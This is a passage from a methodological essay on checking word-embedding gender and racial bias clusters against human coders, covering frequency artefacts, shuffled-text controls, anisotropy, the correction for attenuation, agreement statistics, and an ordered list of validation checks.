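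This matters for r/TheRedPill because the journal version of the King's College method multiplies bias by a frequency score, which favours the common words that word2vec distorts most. The conference paper didn't use that score, but its results also contain a suspicious pattern. The seven adjectives most biased towards women occurred a median of 2,131 times in the comments, and the seven most biased towards men a median of 93 times. Ferrer and colleagues take this to mean that members often use the first set of words when writing about women, and they may be right. But on a forum about women, "she" and "her" could easily outnumber "he" and "his", and the frequency effect would then pull common words towards women. The paper doesn't report how often the group words occur. The team could separate the two explanations by shuffling the forum's comments and running the method again, because any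 lean that remained would be an artefact.

Another check avoids embeddings altogether. Valentini and colleagues also calculated bias from simple counts:

bias(x) = log [P(x near women's words) / P(x near men's words)]

If "gorgeous" makes up 20 of every 100,000 words near the women's words and 5 of every 100,000 near the men's, the ratio is 4 and the score is about 1.39. In the shuffled text, this score leaned slightly towards men but hardly changed with frequency. It is noisy for rare words and can't detect indirect associations, so it works better as a check on the embedding than as a replacement for it. If a cluster leans towards women in the embedding but not in the counts, the difference probably comes from either the frequency effect or an indirect link.

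The same error can also produce false agreement. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) applied the association test to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, measuring whether Black names lay closer to unpleasant words than White names did in each area. The results correlated at 0.23 with residents' average scores on the human Implicit Association Test, and controlling for poverty, education and population hardly weakened the link.

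It fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant when they controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets. Positive words are more common than negative ones, and word2vec tends to place common words near other common words, so rare names end up closer to negative words. The test had mostly measured how rare Black names were, which depends on how many Black people live in an area. Three of the five outside measures had correlated with the test in the wrong direction, which was a warning sign. For example, areas whose White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower bias scores.

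The overall shape of an embedding can distort bias scores too. Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions, but in the older language model GPT-2, two randomly chosen word vectors have an average cosine of 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the vectors of seven models, including the Google News embedding, so that they varied equally in every direction. They ran ten standard association tests on each model before and after, and more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. The models with the most uneven vectors also did better on standard tests of word similarity after rescaling, though this doesn't prove that the new bias results are right. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) raises a related problem for comparisons between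 versions of a model. Further training moves the embeddings, so a bias score may change even when the bias hasn't.

Unstable embeddings are easier to detect, because researchers can retrain them on different samples, and the labels from r/TheRedPill mostly stayed the same after retraining. Retraining doesn't help when the dictionary has the wrong meaning for a word, as with "bumble". Members of the forum also use "plate" for someone they keep seeing only for sex, and "unicorn" for an ideal woman who doesn't exist. The embedding may correctly place such words near "she", but a coder who knows the slang would still disagree with the label.

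The "casual" cluster is a clear case of a label that misses context. The King's College method rates each cluster with a sentiment program, which gives every word a fixed score between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive) and averages the scores. "Casual" and its neighbours scored positive, although Ferrer-Aran and colleagues point out that these words belong to talk that objectifies women. The conference paper has a similar result for r/TheRedPill, where clusters about women's looks averaged 0.475, the highest of the leading labels for either gender, and clusters about men's power averaged 0.087. Someone who relied on these scores would conclude that the forum was kinder to women than to men.

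Researchers could test whether missing context explains a disagreement by showing one group of coders only the cluster's words and another group random sentences that contain them. If the first group agrees with the program's label and the second doesn't, it has missed something in the sentences.

### When the people are wrong

Coders get tired, misread posts and interpret rules differently. Random errors like these make clusters and coders seem to agree less than they do. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 that estimates how much less, known as the correction for attenuation:

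corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose researchers compare the strength of a cluster with coders' counts of stereotyped posts across 50 forums and find a correlation of 0.40. The coders' counts have a reliability of 0.6 and the cluster scores 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. The corrected correlation is

0.40 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.40 / 0.69 ≈ 0.58

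Without random error, the two measures would correlate at about 0.58. The correction also widens the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.14 to 0.61 for the original correlation and from 0.20 to 0.88 for the corrected one, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are random, and unrelated both to each other and to the true values. It also requires the reliabilities of the measures actually used. If 0.6 is the reliability of a single coder but the researchers used the average of two coders, that average has a reliability of 0.75 and the corrected correlation is only 0.52. The program's reliability can mean consistency across training runs, across scoring formulas, or across the words in a list, three kinds that *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) distinguishes. A score may barely change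 from one run to the next but change a lot with a different scoring formula, so a researcher who checks only the runs will overestimate its reliability and correct too little. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the correction turns a correlation of 0.40 into an impossible 1.15, which means that an assumption has failed or an estimate is badly off.

The correction formula applies to correlations, not to Cohen's kappa. When coders sort posts into two categories, their errors depend on the true answer, because they can err on a stereotyped post only by missing it and on any other post only by marking it as stereotyped. Kappa also depends on how common each category is. The formula therefore can't adjust the kappa of 0.241 between BERTopic and the coders of app reviews for disagreements among the coders.

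The correction also does not help with errors that coders share. If two coders both overlook jokes about women, they will agree, their reliability will be high, and the formula will treat their counts as nearly free of error.

Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, found signs of shared errors in a study that wasn't about bias. They took 38,639 short self-descriptions by Twitter users who had mentioned Donald Trump and sorted them into ten clusters with each of three methods. They also made ten fake clusters by assigning descriptions at random. For each cluster, 39 American reviewers looked at ten common words and 20 sample descriptions, and either named the cluster or wrote "None".

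Reviewers rated the words in the fake clusters as fitting together about as well as those in the real ones. They also couldn't name one cluster from the best method, which used embeddings from a language model. That cluster was probably not noise, since many words were far more common in it than in the rest of the collection, and the fake clusters had almost no such words. Miller and Alexander conclude that researchers shouldn't treat human coding as the definitive standard.

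The evidence is somewhat weaker than that conclusion suggests. Everyone in the collection had written about Trump, so a reviewer who called a random cluster "political" was describing it correctly. ChatGPT named the cluster that the reviewers could not, but it also named the fake clusters fairly consistently, so a name from ChatGPT is little evidence that a cluster is real. ChatGPT also made mistakes, such as naming a cluster of emoji-filled descriptions after what the emojis depicted instead of what the descriptions had in common.

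Fake clusters are also a useful control for studies of bias. If people reject a real cluster, researchers can check whether a second group of coders with different backgrounds also rejects it. Coders could also code the same posts again a month later. If their two sets of codes often differ, researchers can hardly expect the program to agree with them.

### When both are right about different things

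A program that clusters words measures association. People who judge its output may instead be thinking of harm, or of whether the association is true of the world. In *StereoTales*, a study of stories written by language models, raters judged only about 15% of the statistically significant associations harmful. The other 85% would count as errors only if the program were meant to detect harmful stereotypes.

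Le Jeune and colleagues gave people and language models identical instructions for rating harm on a five-point scale, and the models' ratings were still 0.11 points lower on average. The gap depended on the subject. The models rated harm 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people did for associations involving age, religion, immigration status, education, income, marital status, politics, employment, and living in a city or the country. For gender, the models' ratings were 0.12 points higher than people's.

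A gap of 0.13 is hardly larger than the overall gap of 0.11, so the smallest of these differences may reflect only the models' general leniency. The larger ones and the reversal on gender are harder to explain that way, and the pattern remained when the researchers subtracted each model's average rating. It was also similar for American, European and Chinese models, so random errors would not explain it.

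Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and of the training meant to make models safe. If they are right, the models have learned a narrower idea of harm than the raters had. But a panel outside the UK might have differed from the models on other subjects. The ratings don't show whose idea of harm is better, but they show that a researcher who replaces human raters with a language model should expect it to miss some of what people object to, especially in clusters about class and education.

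Embeddings also mix the construct with everything else in a text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show that this would cause trouble even if an embedding kept the two apart in separate sets of numbers, c for the construct and z for topic, style and length. The squared distance between two texts would still be the sum of both differences:

|e₁ − e₂|² = |c₁ − c₂|² + |z₁ − z₂|²

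Suppose two posts demean women to the same degree, but one is about the gym and the other about an office. They differ by 0 in how much they demean women and by 9 in topic, for a total of 9. A third post is also about the gym but is harmless. It differs from the demeaning gym post by 4 in how much it demeans women and by 0 in topic, for a total of 4. A program that clusters posts by total difference will correctly put the two gym posts together, while a coder looking for sexism will correctly put the two demeaning posts together.

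The simplest test is to ask coders the question that the program answers. They could record whether each post is about the gym, or whether it uses a given word about a woman or a man, instead of marking posts as sexist. If agreement rises sharply, the coders and the program were originally measuring different constructs. If it stays low, either the coders or the program is making errors. Li and colleagues also recommend anchor texts, examples that experts agree are strong, weak or borderline cases of the construct. If the program's scores for these texts are wrong in a consistent way, they advise revising the measure before collecting more data.

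They propose a further test for topic effects. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct but keep the subject, and researchers subtract the rewrite's score from the original's. If the demeaning gym post and its neutral rewrite get the same score, the program was responding to the topic of the gym. The test works only if the model removes the sexism and nothing else, which people would have to check.

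### When the program has found something new

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues' best candidate for a new finding is the association between women and looks in the Google News embedding. Their clusters for women include one with "curvy" and "voluptuous" and others named after "beautiful" and "lipsticks", while those for men include "hero" and "duty". They write that nobody had tested this embedding for an appearance bias, although that bias produces smaller p-values than the biases earlier researchers had tested.

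The p-values are not a fair comparison, because the program had picked the appearance words for their closeness to the women's words. The association was not new to linguists, since Michael Pearce had reported something similar in general British English in 2008. His finding makes the clusters more credible but less novel. They show that a known pattern also exists in a widely used embedding.

To confirm a discovery, researchers need words and texts that they did not use to make it. For appearance, someone who had not seen the clusters would list words that could describe anyone, such as "tall", "ugly" and "tanned", but not "lipstick". The researchers would then run the association test on an embedding trained on different news articles, and repeat the test on an embedding trained on a shuffled version of those articles to rule out the frequency effect. They would have to state beforehand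 how large a difference would count as confirmation.

Coders would also need to read news articles. Google released the Google News vectors but not the text behind them, so the articles would have to come from other newspapers from the same years. Coders could compare how often reporters describe the looks of women and men in similar positions, such as politicians or athletes. If the association appears in both the new embedding and the coders' counts, it reflects a bias in news writing. If it appears only in the original embedding, the cause is more likely to be an error or a peculiarity of the Google News collection.

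Coders may also have missed a theme because their codebook had no category for it. Telling them what to look for is risky, because people readily find stereotypes once someone has suggested them. Researchers could tell half of the coders the cluster's theme and the other half a made-up theme, and have both groups read the same posts. If the coders find the made-up theme about as often as the cluster's theme, their agreement with the cluster doesn't confirm that its theme is in the posts.

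### Finding where they disagree

A single agreement score can't show whether coders and clusters disagree a little everywhere or a lot about one kind of post. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) developed a method that can, in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, though their study concerns search engines, not bias. Human assessors and four language models had judged whether the document was relevant to the query in about 20,600 query-document pairs. The researchers computed an embedding for each pair and grouped the pairs into regions of similar meaning without using the judgements. They then measured agreement between people and models separately in each region.

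The disagreements were concentrated in certain regions. For the query "nonconformity in earth science", people accepted passages about geology, while the models interpreted "nonconformity" as social opposition. Many other disagreements were about definitions, where the models accepted only a dictionary entry and people also accepted a description. The gap between people and models was smaller and steadier among pairs that fitted into no region, where the researchers had expected the most disagreement.

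The same procedure would work for coded forum posts. Suppose a program and a coder agree on 90% of posts overall, but on only 60% of the posts that quote someone else. A researcher who reads the quotations might find that the program treats every quoted insult as the writer's own opinion, which is a machine error. If two coders also disagree with each other on these posts, the rules for quotations are probably unclear. If the coders agree with each other and the program's clusters are stable, the program and the coders may be measuring different things, or the program may have detected a theme missing from the codebook.

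Mohtadi and Demartini don't rely on kappa, because it can fall to around zero in regions where nearly every item belongs to one category, even when the two sides agree on most items. They use a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two sides mark. Take a coder and a program that each mark 10 of 100 posts and agree on 90 posts in all, as in the example that gave a kappa of 0.44. Chance agreement is now 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and

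AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88

This high score can be misleading for rare stereotypes. A program that marked no posts would also agree with the coder on 90 posts, and its AC1 would be 0.89, slightly higher than the AC1 of the program that found half of the stereotyped posts. Researchers should therefore report both statistics, along with how many of the posts marked by either the coder or the program were marked by both.

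Small regions can also produce large gaps in agreement by chance. Mohtadi and Demartini treat a gap of at least 0.5 in AC1 between a query's best and worst regions as one sign of trouble. But if a coder and a program had an 80% chance of agreeing on every post, and each of five regions contained ten posts, the gap between the highest and lowest agreement would average about 28 percentage points. Researchers can estimate the gap expected by chance by randomly reassigning the posts to regions many times. They should also build the regions with a different embedding from the one that produced the bias clusters, because two kinds of post that the original embedding fails to separate would end up in the same region, which would hide the problem.

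### An order for the checks

The order of these checks matters because an error found early can make the later checks unnecessary. Discovery comes last because it is the explanation a team with a new method most wants to believe.

1. Write down what the cluster is supposed to show and exactly what the coders or raters were asked. If the two differ, put the program's question to some of the coders and see whether the disagreement disappears. Use anchor texts to check that the program's scores fit the definition.
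2. Run the whole method on shuffled text. Discard any association that is no stronger than those the shuffled text produces.
3. Retrain the embedding on different samples, rescale the vectors, and compare the cluster's words with simple counts. If the cluster depends on one of these choices, report that.
4. Read at least 50 random sentences that contain the cluster's words, looking for slang, quotation, irony and names. Correct the label if it doesn't fit.
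5. Test the people. Add random clusters to the task, have a second group of coders repeat part of the work, and measure how often coders agree with one another. If the comparison is a correlation, correct it for attenuation and report both figures.
6. Measure agreement region by region, and read the posts in the regions where it is lowest.
7. If the disagreement remains, treat the cluster as a possible discovery. State what would confirm or refute it, then test it on new text with words that someone else has chosen.
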